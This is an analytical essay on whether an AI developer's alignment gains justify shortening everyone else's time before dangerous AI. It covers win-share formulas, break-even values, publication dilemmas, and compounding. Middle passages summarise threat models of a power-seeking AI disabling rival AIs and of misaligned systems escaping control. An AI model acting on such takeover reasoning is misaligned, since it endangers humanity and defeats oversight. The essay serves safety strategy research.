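# Weighing one developer's chance of solving alignment against the time left to everyone else

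## The choice and where it arises

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, reliably enough to avoid causing a catastrophe. Nobody yet knows how to do this with confidence for systems far more capable than today's, and several companies are racing to build such systems. Sometimes one of these companies, or an outside research group, can take a step that improves its own chance of solving alignment but also brings dangerous AI closer for everyone. Publishing a safety technique that makes models more useful can do this, as can founding a safety-minded company that competes at the front of the field. The step does good on balance only if the gain in one developer's chances outweighs the time that all the others lose.

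### Alignment, competition and time

Earlier writers used "alignment" in a more demanding sense. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 of intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein soon afterwards called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, cites both statements and notes the obvious problem that people disagree about what human values are. The narrower sense, in which a system does what its developers intend without disaster, avoids that disagreement. Nielsen's other point still applies, that a solution for one AI system is not a solution for all of them. An enemy's system may respect nobody's values even if one's own system is aligned.

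An alignment failure in a weak system is mostly a nuisance. The danger grows with capability because, as the economist Li Gan argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a more capable model is both more likely to pursue goals its developers did not intend and better able to escape their control. The worst outcome is an existential catastrophe, which kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The *success probability* is the chance that advanced AI arrives without misalignment causing such a catastrophe. A rise from 60 to 65 percent is a gain of 5 percentage points, or 5 "points".

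Competition is the main reason developers don't wait until they are ready. The companies at the frontier (the most capable models of the day) compete for commercial leadership, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Gan adds that the incentives favor speed even for a firm that takes the danger seriously. A catastrophe would hit every laboratory, but a firm that speeds up counts only its own share of the added risk and keeps the whole benefit of arriving early.

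More time before dangerous AI might help because researchers could learn more about alignment and governments could prepare. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the case for delay on both grounds in Axios' *First look* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, as saying that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. These are judgements by people close to the work, not measurements. If nobody learned anything about safety during the extra year, while models that already carried some danger stayed in use, the year would only add exposure to that danger.

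### The choice in one example

Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to start a research programme. Its leaders expect the programme to raise their own success probability, the chance that the outcome is good if they build the AI system that decides it, from 60 to 65 percent. The programme will also turn up cheaper ways to train capable models, and as these spread, everyone else will have six months less before dangerous AI arrives. (These numbers are illustrative.)

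We cannot answer that from the two figures alone. The 5 points help the world only if this laboratory gets there first, and the probability that it does is its *win share*. The six months are the *time cost*, and how much they matter depends on what the other developers would have done with them. The laboratory probably should go ahead if it is nearly certain to win and its rivals would have wasted the half-year. But if it has only a slim chance of winning, and its rivals are careful and badly needed that time, going ahead would bring a small improvement for the laboratory and a large loss for everyone else.

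Three terms from economics and decision theory come up constantly in this comparison, and each has a way of going wrong.

A *marginal* effect is the effect of one more unit, given everything already in place. If a hundred safety researchers have together raised a laboratory's chance of success by 10 percentage points, each has added a tenth of a point on average. The marginal contribution is that of the hundred-and-first researcher, who may add much less because her colleagues took the best projects. Similarly, a laboratory deciding whether to publish one more paper needs to know what that paper would change, which may differ greatly from the value of publishing in general.

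*Counterfactual* means relative to what would have happened otherwise. If a laboratory publishes a training trick in January and a rival would have found it by April, the publication brought the trick forward by three months. The laboratory is responsible only for the harm and benefit of the trick arriving three months earlier.

*Expected value* is the average of all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a result has a 10 percent chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by twelve months and otherwise has no effect, the expected loss of time is 0.1 × 12, or 1.2 months. The actual loss will be either twelve months or zero, but the expected loss is the right figure to compare with a gain that is also uncertain.

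### Decisions that have this form

Publication is the most familiar case. A group that finds a way to make models safer has to share it if other developers are to use it, but readers will also use whatever else in the work helps them. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the alignment company Conjecture, gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon. Once it was public, laboratories trained their models to reason this way, and capabilities rose significantly.

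Sometimes the news that something works is enough to help rivals. Hobbhahn and Räuker, in an essay on the trade-offs of speeding up AI, cite a claim by the open-research group EleutherAI that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was done the moment the paper was published. EleutherAI was defending its plan to release a similar model, so it had a reason to put the figure high, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure this. The mechanism is still plausible, because a rival that knows a result is possible can budget for it. Hobbhahn and Räuker also mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took the opposite approach and decided to keep its results private by default.

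Secrecy does not remove the problem when the safety work also makes models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. The resulting model does more of what people want, which also makes it a better product. Any advance in general capability that safety work causes as a side effect is called the work's *capability externality*.

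The choice also arises when a safety-focused laboratory decides whether to enter the frontier or stay there. At the frontier it can study the most capable models directly, and it has some chance of building the decisive system itself, but it is also one more competitor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, presents Anthropic as a middle way between building recklessly and leaving the technology to others, including authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) bases the case on the number of developers, arguing that when a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. Amodei is a founder defending his own company, and he could well be right, but the argument also needs an estimate of how much faster the rest of the field moves because the company exists.

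A laboratory that pauses alone reverses the trade, giving up part of its win share and giving the others some time, insofar as they were following its lead. How much it gives up depends on the size of that lead. Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), cites an estimate that, if the leader stopped, its nearest competitor would take roughly twelve months to catch up. If that estimate is right, a three-month pause would use up a quarter of the lead, and an eighteen-month pause would put the competitor ahead. This is one reason many proposals instead call for a *common rule*, a limit on speed that binds every developer.

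### How the question developed

The underlying idea predates the companies. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that nobody could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed *differential technological development*, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. For instance, vaccines should come before biological weapons. His rule of thumb was to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The success probability is a narrower version of this measure that covers only misalignment.

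Bostrom wrote in an aside in the paper that advances which help attack and defence equally are neutral, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes them. Then they are an advantage, because they widen its lead. The modern argument for having a safety-minded company at the frontier is much the same, with a laboratory in place of the country. Bostrom also thought it desirable to get superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) early, because it would help against other dangers such as nanotechnology.

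Nielsen suspects that few people today would classify superintelligence under safety, and he uses this reversal to ask whether the category is sound. Some well-informed people tell him that a given technology is obviously defensive, while others, equally well-informed, tell him that it is obviously offensive. A missile shield, for example, protects a country but may also tempt it to strike first. He sensibly advises re-evaluating each line of work regularly and getting independent opinions, but this gives a laboratory little to go on. The difficulty is worse for RLHF, which plainly belongs on both sides. Bostrom's principle favors protective work over dangerous work, but it doesn't specify how much added danger a given gain in protection would justify.

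The forum disputes of 2022 and 2023 were largely about that rate. Some researchers held that their work did good on balance because it advanced alignment more than capabilities. Nate Soares objected in 2022 that work with a favourable ratio can still do more harm than good if the missing part of alignment needs *serial time*, the calendar time that research takes however many people work on it.

Hobbhahn and Räuker sorted the positions into four:

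- Any acceleration is bad.
- Some acceleration is tolerable as a side effect of useful safety work.
- Safety-minded actors should hold the state of the art so that they can decide who gets access to it.
- Acceleration is good, because alignment is solved or soon will be.

They found little support for the last view and no clear favorite among the others. I think their most useful observation, which explains why the dispute exists, is that the first view would be the default if everyone in AI worked on alignment. The second and third become attractive only because other developers keep going anyway.

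In January 2023 Paul Christiano defended his own work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Conjecture's essay, published three weeks later, quotes his two main points and answers them. Christiano argued that incidental capability progress from safety research is a small part of total progress, and that others would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. He also warned of an *overhang*, which is capability that existing resources allow but nobody has yet drawn out. If people underestimate AI for longer, he argued, change comes later but more abruptly. Conjecture replied that what looks obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to the field, that drawing out an overhang is the same as advancing capabilities, and that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own.

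Conjecture also argued that a small early advance on an exponential curve brings catastrophe significantly closer. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a one-off advance shifts all later dates by the same amount. If capability doubled every twelve months, for example, a one-off improvement of 10 percent would bring every later milestone about 1.7 months closer. For a larger effect, the advance must also raise the rate of growth, perhaps by drawing in investment. Conjecture's point about motives is stronger. Money and prestige reward capability work, and any one group can go ahead without asking the others, so there will be many plausible excuses for acceleration.

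A forum reply, *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, offered John von Neumann as a counterexample. He helped build the first nuclear weapons and then helped shape the doctrine of deterrence that, according to the reply, kept the peace. The analogy is weak because deterrence works only if the weapons do what their owners intend, and it is uncertain whether advanced AI would.

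By 2026 the argument had moved from forums to company heads and economists. The AI Futures Project set out domestic measures in *How to pace the US frontier*, where pacing means controlling when AI systems above a given capability level appear. Amodei then called for a slower frontier in September, and formal models followed within weeks. Fudenberg and Koh analysed two firms that choose their speed while safety advances at a fixed rate, and Gan built a series of models in which safety knowledge accumulates as capability grows. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explicitly links to Bostrom by describing the movement of computing power between safety and capability research as a quantitative form of differential technological development. The exchange rate now appears in an equation, though the risk figures in Gan's equations are scenario judgements, not estimates.

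### The order of the comparison

The laboratory that could raise its chance of solving alignment by 5 percentage points, while leaving everyone else with six months less, can decide in five steps. Each step uses the result of the one before.

1. Express the gain and the loss in the same unit, points of success probability for the world as a whole. This is where the win share comes in.
2. Estimate the time cost against the counterfactual. "Six months" is a claim about what rivals would have discovered without help, and it needs evidence.
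3. Establish whether extra time lowers the risk at all and, if it does, how many points one more year is worth.
4. Allow for rivals' responses. They may copy the laboratory, speed up to catch it or slow down with it, and any of these changes the figures from the earlier steps.
5. Decide with ranges in place of single numbers, and correct for bias, since the people who make the estimates are often the people who want to go ahead.

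## Writing the comparison down

To measure a laboratory's gain and everyone else's lost time in the same unit, we need a formula that includes each actor's chances. The simplest formula assumes that the first AI system powerful enough to settle the outcome does so, and that nothing built later changes it.

### The win-share formula

Let wᵢ be actor i's win share, and let aᵢ be the probability that things go well if that actor builds the deciding system. Exactly one actor wins, so the win shares add up to 1. The world's success probability S is then the average of the actors' chances, weighted by their win shares:

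S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Suppose a laboratory has a win share of 0.20 and would succeed with probability 0.40, while its rivals together hold the other 0.80 and would succeed with probability 0.30. Then S = 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.32.

The term aᵢ is the laboratory's chance of solving alignment in the cases where it wins, which may be lower than its overall chance. For example, a laboratory might be equally likely to work carefully, with a 0.50 probability of success, or to hurry, with a 0.30 probability. Its overall chance is 0.40, but if it wins only when it hurries, aᵢ is 0.30.

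Models of AI races have used this formula for about ten years, usually with payoffs added. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it. Each firm has some capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows the firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level.

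*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), does the same for two states. In its model, a state that races towards superintelligence avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85 if it wins, and a state that pauses to maximise safety avoids it with certainty. Removing the payoffs for winning, losing and catastrophe from the expression for a state's expected utility gives the formula above with two actors.

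Who wins matters for safety only if the actors differ in how safe they are. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses one probability of doom for an uncontrolled race, whichever side wins. Every aᵢ is then the same number, and the weighted average equals that number whatever the win shares are. A laboratory that wants to justify itself by its win share therefore needs evidence that it is safer than its rivals.

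The formula treats success as all or nothing, assumes that somebody builds the deciding system, and leaves out misuse and war. Its biggest simplification is that only the winner's system counts, and relaxing this can reverse the answer.

### The break-even value

An action can enter the sum in three places. It can raise the laboratory's own success probability from a to a′. It can move some win share, Δw, from rivals to the laboratory. And it can take time from everyone, which lowers all the success probabilities together. Let b be the average success probability of the rivals that lose win share, t the time cost in years, and v the value of a year in points. The change in the world's success probability is

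ΔS = w(a′ − a) + Δw(a′ − b) − tv

The laboratory's own improvement, a′ − a, counts only in proportion to its win share. A shift in win share counts in proportion to how much safer the laboratory is than the rivals it displaces. The lost time, tv, counts in full, because v already averages over everyone who might win. (For a long delay v would change along the way, but for half a year a constant is good enough.)

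Setting ΔS to zero and solving for v gives the *break-even value*, the value of a year at which the gain and the time cost cancel:

break-even value = [w(a′ − a) + Δw(a′ − b)] / t

The laboratory with a win share of 0.20 has a research programme that adds 5 points to its own success probability but shortens everyone's time before dangerous AI by half a year. If the programme doesn't change the win shares, it adds 0.20 × 5 = 1 point to the world's success probability, before counting the lost time. Dividing that point by half a year gives a break-even value of 2 points a year. The programme does good on balance if one more year before dangerous AI is worth less than that.

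Suppose the programme also makes the laboratory more competitive, raising its win share from 0.20 to 0.25. Its success probability rises from 0.40 to 0.45, and its rivals' is 0.30. Before the programme, S is 0.32, as above. Afterwards, leaving out the lost time, it is 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.3375. The gain is 1.75 points for the half-year, so the break-even value is 3.5 points a year, three quarters higher than it would be without the extra win share.

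How much the extra win share helps depends on which rival loses it. If it comes from a reckless rival with a success probability of 0.10, the break-even value rises to 5.5 points a year. If it comes from a careful rival with a success probability of 0.50, the break-even value falls to 1.5 points, below the 2 points for a laboratory that gained no win share. A laboratory's higher chance of winning is therefore a reason to go ahead only when a less careful actor would otherwise have won.

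Safety work can also reduce a developer's chance of winning the race. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives a rough sense of how much this matters. Suppose two evenly matched states each have a 50 percent chance of winning and an 85 percent chance of success if they win. One of them then pauses alone, which raises its own success probability by 15 points. If its chance of winning stayed at 50 percent, the world's chance of success would rise by 7.5 points. At the lower of the two uncertainty settings that Roussel and colleagues plot, however, pausing cuts its chance of winning to about 18 percent, which makes a win more likely for the rival, whose success probability is now 15 points lower. This reduces the gain by about 4.8 points, to 2.7. The figures come from an assumed contest function, so only the pattern carries over to real laboratories.

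How such a total divides between better alignment and a larger win share depends on which is added first. In the example with 1.75 points, alignment gets 1 point and win share gets 0.75 if the alignment gain is added first, but alignment gets 1.25 and win share gets 0.5 if the order is reversed. Gan runs into the same problem with larger numbers when he asks how much of the risk from racing comes from competition for a commercial prize. Removing that competition closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule if he removes it first, but only 39 percent if he removes it second. The decision depends on the total, so calculating S before and after is safer than adding up separate effects.

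### Whose success counts

The formula counts the success of whoever arrives first. Alternatively, one aligned system might be enough to protect everybody, or one misaligned system might be enough to ruin everything. The same action is worth evaluating under all three assumptions.

The laboratory, A, has one rival, B, and their win shares are 0.20 and 0.80. The action raises A's success probability from 0.40 to 0.45, after allowing for the time A loses. B loses time and gets nothing in return, so its success probability falls from 0.30 to 0.28. All these numbers are illustrative.

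If the first to arrive decides the outcome, the world gains 0.20 × 5 = 1 point through A and loses 0.80 × 2 = 1.6 points through B, a net loss of 0.6 points. A's gain is 2.5 times B's loss, but B is four times as likely to arrive first. The action would break even if A's chance of arriving first were about 0.29.

If one success is enough, the world fails only when both actors fail. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 before the action and 0.55 × 0.72 = 0.396 after it. The probability of success rises by 2.4 percentage points, from 58 to 60.4 percent.

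If every actor must succeed, the probabilities of success multiply instead. The chance that all succeed is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 before and 0.45 × 0.28 = 0.126 after, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. Win shares are not included because the order of arrival no longer matters.

Next, replace B with four rivals just like it, each with a win share of 0.20. Now the action does harm whichever structure holds.

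| Structure | One rival: success before and after (%) | Change in points | Four rivals: success before and after (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to arrive decides | 32.0 → 31.4 | −0.6 | 32.0 → 31.4 | −0.6 |
| One success suffices | 58.0 → 60.4 | +2.4 | 85.6 → 85.2 | −0.4 |
| Every actor must succeed | 12.0 → 12.6 | +0.6 | 0.324 → 0.277 | −0.047 |

The number of rivals matters so much because the actors' probabilities are multiplied together, so the action's benefit to A counts once while its harm counts once for each rival. When one success suffices, the action multiplies A's probability of failure by 0.917 (from 0.60 to 0.55) and each rival's by 1.029 (from 0.70 to 0.72). Three rivals almost cancel A's improvement, and with a fourth the action makes it more likely that everyone fails. When every actor must succeed, the action multiplies A's probability of success by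 1.125 and each rival's by 0.933, so two rivals are enough for the action to lower the overall probability of success.

So far the calculation has given a safe outcome the same weight whoever brings it about, but a laboratory may not. In the race model that Bova and colleagues restate, "enmity" measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as disaster). If the first of A and B to arrive decides the outcome, an enmity of 0 gives the same loss of 0.6 points from the action as before. With an enmity of 1, A ignores what happens when B wins and counts a gain of 1 point. The loss becomes a gain once enmity exceeds 0.375. A laboratory whose leaders regard a rival's safe victory as 40 percent as bad as a catastrophe would therefore find the action very slightly worthwhile, even though it makes catastrophe more likely.

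### Which structure fits AI

The first to arrive determines the outcome if it can stop everyone else from catching up. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, works out when an AI that seeks power and wants to disable any competitor could do this. The first AI shuts out the second if preparing an attack takes less time than the second AI's lag (how much later it starts) plus the time it needs to prepare a defence. In one example, the average lag is 60 (days, say), the attack takes 6 and the defence 3, and the first AI is almost certain to end up alone. In another, the lag is 15, the attack takes 30 and the defence 3, and the first AI's chance of ending up alone is about 0.3 percent.

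Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that attacks will be quick compared with both lags and defences. They draw partly on cybersecurity, where an attacker with a small budget needs just one flaw that the defender has missed, though they add that the advantage may pass to the defender as both sides spend more. If the front-runner were a year ahead when it built the first such system, that system would decide the outcome if it could prepare its attack within the year. That doesn't seem hard for a very capable system, but nobody has measured how long an attack would take because no such system exists yet.

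The model also implies that an action can change the structure itself, because anything that helps the others catch up shortens the lag. A laboratory that publishes a useful technique may make it less likely that the first system decides the outcome, so the formula it used to justify publication may not apply afterwards.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists other reasons a race might not be winner-take-all. Several actors may reach the capability at about the same time, or espionage and independent discovery may spread it before anyone can monopolise it. Roussel and colleagues concede that the loser of the race they model might in reality continue and build its own superintelligence, which would change the probability that humans lose control.

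One success is enough only if an aligned AI can protect people from misaligned ones, or if its developers can pass on what they know in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are fairly hopeful about a weaker version of this, in which there is a critical mass of aligned systems rather than just one. They would rather live with a large population of AIs, a tenth of them aligned, than stake everything on a single AI with a one-in-ten chance of being aligned. They acknowledge that a long war between AIs could kill the bystanders.

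Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is much less hopeful. He argues that in many scenarios good AIs would fail to stop bad ones, because attack is easier than defence, people would not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and resources are limited. If he is right, the world is close to the case where every actor must succeed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises a more ordinary version of the same concern, noting that one company's strong security gives limited protection if competitors release vulnerable systems that criminals can exploit.

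Gan's model of the AI industry has this structure too, since a catastrophe at any laboratory hits them all. In his baseline, the three laboratories together have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If that risk is split equally, each laboratory has a 63 percent chance of getting through safely, while the industry as a whole has only a 25 percent chance, because 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.25. The laboratories in Gan's model also compete, but for a commercial prize, and winning it does not decide whether everyone survives. A laboratory's market share is different from its win share, which may be much harder to estimate.

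Humanity may not survive even if several developers solve alignment. The forum essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers superintelligences that obey the people who control them, and concludes that humanity could survive them if there are only a handful, under a few governments. The danger in this case comes from the people giving the orders. The success probability leaves out this danger, but it grows with the number of actors much as the risk of failed alignment does.

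The choice of structure also affects when rival developers have reason to pause. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent later ones, so only the winner's alignment matters. Under that assumption, two sides that both fear catastrophe still need assurance about each other before it is in their interest to pause. In a reply to a reader, the author notes that if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom, mutual pausing is the only stable outcome over a range of high risks.

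Katja Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that the AI situation differs from a classic arms race because the winner may be advanced AI itself. She thought the decision whether to rush should depend on facts such as how much safety one gets by going slower and what one party's safety investments achieve. The second of these is close to the choice between structures, because safety work at one laboratory helps the world most when one success is enough and least when any of several careless actors can cause the catastrophe.

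A laboratory that cannot tell which structure holds can weight the results by the probability of each. In the example with one rival, suppose that either the first to arrive decides the outcome or one aligned AI is enough to protect everyone. The action breaks even if the second case has a 20 percent chance, since the expected loss (0.8 × 0.6) then equals the expected gain (0.2 × 2.4). Any higher chance favors the action. With four rivals, no weighting favors it, as long as the actors' successes are independent.

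### What independence assumes

Independence means that knowing whether one actor succeeded wouldn't change your estimate of the others' chances. That is hard to believe of laboratories that hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train similar models in similar ways. Most of them will probably succeed if alignment is easy, and perhaps none will if it is very hard.

At the opposite extreme, success depends entirely on how hard the problem is. A is better prepared, so it succeeds whenever B does and in some further cases. If one success is enough, the overall chance of success equals A's probability, which rises by 5 points. If every actor must succeed, it equals B's probability, which falls by 2 points, compared with a gain of 0.6 points in the independent case. A 23 percent chance that the actors' fates are linked in this way, with independence otherwise, is enough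 to reduce that gain to zero.

With four rivals, linking the actors' outcomes makes the action beneficial in one structure. When one success is enough, the loss of 0.4 points becomes a gain of 5, because the four rivals never succeed where A fails, so their lost time doesn't lower the overall chance of success. The action still does harm in the other two structures. When the first to arrive decides, it makes no difference whether the outcomes are independent, because only one actor's success counts.

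Several writers give reasons to expect the outcomes of different AI systems to be correlated. *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that if the AIs of a period are much alike, the alignment of the first advanced one is highly correlated with that of all the later ones. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work on AI safety and AI ethics, cites the concern that AI agents built from the same components could share vulnerabilities and ways of failing. It found six papers that connect the two fields on the safety of many AI systems together, so there is little research to draw on.

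The same issue arises inside a single laboratory. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start from defence in depth, which means using several alignment techniques because none guarantees safety. They ask whether those techniques fail independently or together. Two techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time will both fail 1 percent of the time if their failures are independent, and up to 10 percent of the time if they are not.

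Linked fates also weaken the case for preferring many AIs to one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the law of large numbers to conclude that a tenth of the AIs would be on humanity's side, but that law requires the AIs' outcomes to be largely independent. If all the AIs share a single fate, there is a 10 percent chance that all of them are aligned and a 90 percent chance that none is, the same odds humanity had with a single AI.

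### Errors in setting up the comparison

Choosing the wrong baseline can by itself decide the answer. The forum essay *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* compares a race between the United States and China with a United States that gives up and lets China build advanced AI alone. Its guesses for the risk of existential catastrophe are 10 percent if the United States wins a race, 20 percent if China wins one, and 15 percent if China proceeds without a race. On these numbers, and considering only survival, racing is better if the United States has more than a 50 percent chance of winning.

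But it is a mistake to compare racing at full speed only with stopping, because a country can usually slow down instead. Suppose a slower United States still won half the time, with a 5 percent risk, and China's risk stayed at 15 percent. The chance of survival would be 90 percent. Racing would match that only if the United States were certain to win. A laboratory makes the same mistake if it defends a particular paper by comparing the world with one where the laboratory doesn't exist.

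The win share in that essay depends on how the two countries' arrival dates are modelled. The essay puts China one year behind but draws the dates independently from very wide distributions, so the United States comes first in only about 53 percent of cases. A commenter suggested taking China's date as the American date plus a year, give or take another year, and the author agreed that this was better. With a standard deviation of one year, the American win share becomes about 84 percent. This change, which has nothing to do with safety, raises the survival advantage of racing over giving up from 0.3 points to 3.4.

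A simpler error is to leave out the win share, which is easy to do when thinking mostly about one's own laboratory. Five points for half a year then seems to give a break-even value of 10 points a year. For a laboratory with a win share of 0.20, the correct value is 2 points a year, so the error makes the programme look five times as good as it is. The exaggeration is larger for laboratories with a smaller win share.

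People usually count a benefit twice when an action raises both the success probability and the win share. They multiply the 5-point gain by the new win share of 0.25 to get 1.25 points, then multiply the extra win share of 0.05 by the new 15-point advantage over rivals to get 0.75. The total of 2 points is too high because both products include the 5-point gain on the extra win share. The correct total is 1.75, and the error raises the break-even value from 3.5 to 4 points a year.

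Lost time can also be counted twice. A's rise from 0.40 to 0.45 already allows for the time that A loses. If everyone's lost time, including A's, is worth 2 points, subtracting all of it from A's 1-point contribution gives a loss of 1 point instead of 0.6. To avoid this, one can either measure A's gain as if no time had been lost and then subtract everyone's lost time, or use A's net gain and subtract only the rivals' lost time.

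The last error is to confuse percentage points with relative changes. The essay on racing China describes the fall in risk from 20 to 15 percent as a reduction of 5 percent. It is a fall of 5 points, or a quarter of the risk. A literal 5 percent reduction would be only 1 point, to 19 percent. Likewise, a laboratory that reports a "5 percent improvement" on a success probability of 40 percent may mean a rise to 45 percent or to 42. In the example where win share doesn't change, the break-even value is 2 points a year for a rise to 45 percent and 0.8 for a rise to 42.

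Many risk models also work in cumulative hazard, which is easy to mistake for probability. Gan warns that his value of a month is a reduction in hazard, not in percentage points. A cumulative hazard H leaves a success probability of e^(−H), so the same reduction in hazard raises that probability more when success is already likely. Lowering the hazard by 0.01 adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the success probability when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, and nearly a full point when it is 6 percent.

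## Estimating how much time the action takes from others

The break-even value depends as much on the time lost as on the gain, and so far we have only assumed the six months in the running example. To check a figure like that, we have to compare when dangerous AI would arrive if the laboratory went ahead with when it would arrive if the laboratory didn't.

### From a useful trick to a lost month

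Four things go into the estimate:

1. The size of the advance, measured by how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress.
2. The head start, meaning how much later somebody else would have found the same thing.
3. The spread. A trick that stays inside one laboratory speeds up that laboratory alone, and it brings dangerous AI forward only if the laboratory is at or near the front.
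4. The money and people that the advance draws in, which may speed up the field long after the trick itself is old news.

Suppose a training trick is worth four months of progress, and rivals would have found it ten months later. The time lost is probably much less than either four or ten months, because the rivals would have had the trick after ten months anyway. Their only lasting gain is the extra work they did with it in the meantime. If the trick made their research 5 percent faster during those ten months, they end up half a month ahead of where they would have been, so the time lost is half a month.

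More time is lost if nobody else would have found the trick before dangerous AI arrived. Suppose dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in 40 months. The field then keeps the four months and also works 5 percent faster throughout, so dangerous AI arrives about 5.7 months early. If this case has a 10 percent chance, the expected loss is 0.1 × 5.7 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about one month. All these inputs are illustrative. More than half of that month comes from the unlikely case, so it's worth putting more effort into estimating whether anyone else would have found the trick than exactly when.

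By this standard, six months is a very large loss of time. If rivals would have found the laboratory's cheaper training methods within a year, the methods would have to make all the rivals' research 50 percent faster until then to cause a six-month loss. A 5 percent speedup causes a loss of 0.6 months, which raises the programme's break-even value from 2 points a year to 20 if the win shares don't change.

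The head start applies to the benefit as well. A reader told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work on it must have been neutral. He replied that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main effect anything has in most of science and engineering. By the reader's logic, he said, scaling up language models would be neutral too. If a safety technique would have appeared ten months later without its inventor, the world gains only ten months of use from the inventor's work.

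This gives researchers a reason to keep some ideas private. A reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay against withholding work for fear of speeding up AI, discusses ideas that people will necessarily discover on the way to advanced AI. It advises researchers to keep thinking about such an idea in private, wait for somebody else to publish it, and only then discuss the safety research that builds on it. This works well if the research can wait, but if other safety researchers need the idea now, they lose the same months as everyone else.

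### Whether an early advance compounds

A February 2023 essay by Conjecture gives a reason to think estimates like these are too low. Its graph shows two exponential curves of AI capability, one raised slightly above the other early on, and a line marking the first "lethal" AI. The raised curve reaches that line much sooner.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, objected under Conjecture's post that the "small" increase in the graph was equal to a third to a half of all the time left, or as much progress as everyone else combined would make in that time. Another reader made the same point, arguing that if a jump in capability brings dangerous AI from 15 years away to 10, the jump itself amounts to five years of progress. Shah asked for equations with actual numbers because he thought they would make it obvious that the model was unreasonable.

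If capability C grows exponentially, so that dC/dt = kC, the field takes ln(m)/k to multiply its capability by m. Somebody who multiplies it by m overnight therefore brings every later milestone forward by ln(m)/k, whether that milestone was two years away or twenty. One reply calls exponentials "memoryless" for this reason.

Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to illustrate compounding. In its example, a discovery attracts 2 billion dollars of extra investment now, which grows by 20 percent a year and is worth far more than 2 billion after ten years. That is correct (it comes to about 12.4 billion), but other investment grows too. Suppose the field's total investment is 100 billion dollars and also grows by 20 percent a year. The extra money is 2 percent of the total at the start and still 2 percent ten years later, and the field reaches each level of investment about 1.3 months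 earlier. The same is true of the curves on the graph, where the vertical gap in amount widens but the horizontal gap in time stays the same.

A reader more sympathetic to Conjecture suggested that its claim might hold on a hyperbolic curve, which rises faster than any exponential. Growth could look like this if AI systems did more and more of the research that improves them. In the simplest version, capability C grows as dC/dt = kC², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability would become infinite after a time of 1/(kC). This cannot literally happen, but we can treat that date as the arrival of dangerous AI. A 10 percent improvement in capability then divides the time left by 1.1, which removes 10.9 months if ten years are left and 2.2 months if two years are left. On an exponential curve that doubles every year, the same improvement removes 1.7 months in both cases.

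On a hyperbolic curve, a given percentage improvement does take more time from others if it comes early, so this part of Conjecture's claim is correct. But the time lost is still only the time the field would have needed to make the same improvement. With ten years to go, the field would have needed 10.9 months to improve by 10 percent, because progress at that stage is slow. The time lost can be calculated this way for any curve on which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached, including the simplest S-curve, the shape that Conjecture expects progress to follow. A laboratory therefore only needs to know how fast the field is moving when the advance appears, not the shape of the curve.

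The rule fails when progress also depends on something else. If the field is waiting for chip factories that open on a fixed date, a jump in software brings dangerous AI forward by less than the rule predicts. If the advance permanently speeds up research, for example by attracting investment that would not otherwise have come, the effect is larger. Research that runs 1 percent faster brings dangerous AI forward by about 1.2 months if it was ten years away, but by only about a tenth of a month if it was one year away. This is the kind of compounding Conjecture had in mind, and it comes more from money and people than from the technique.

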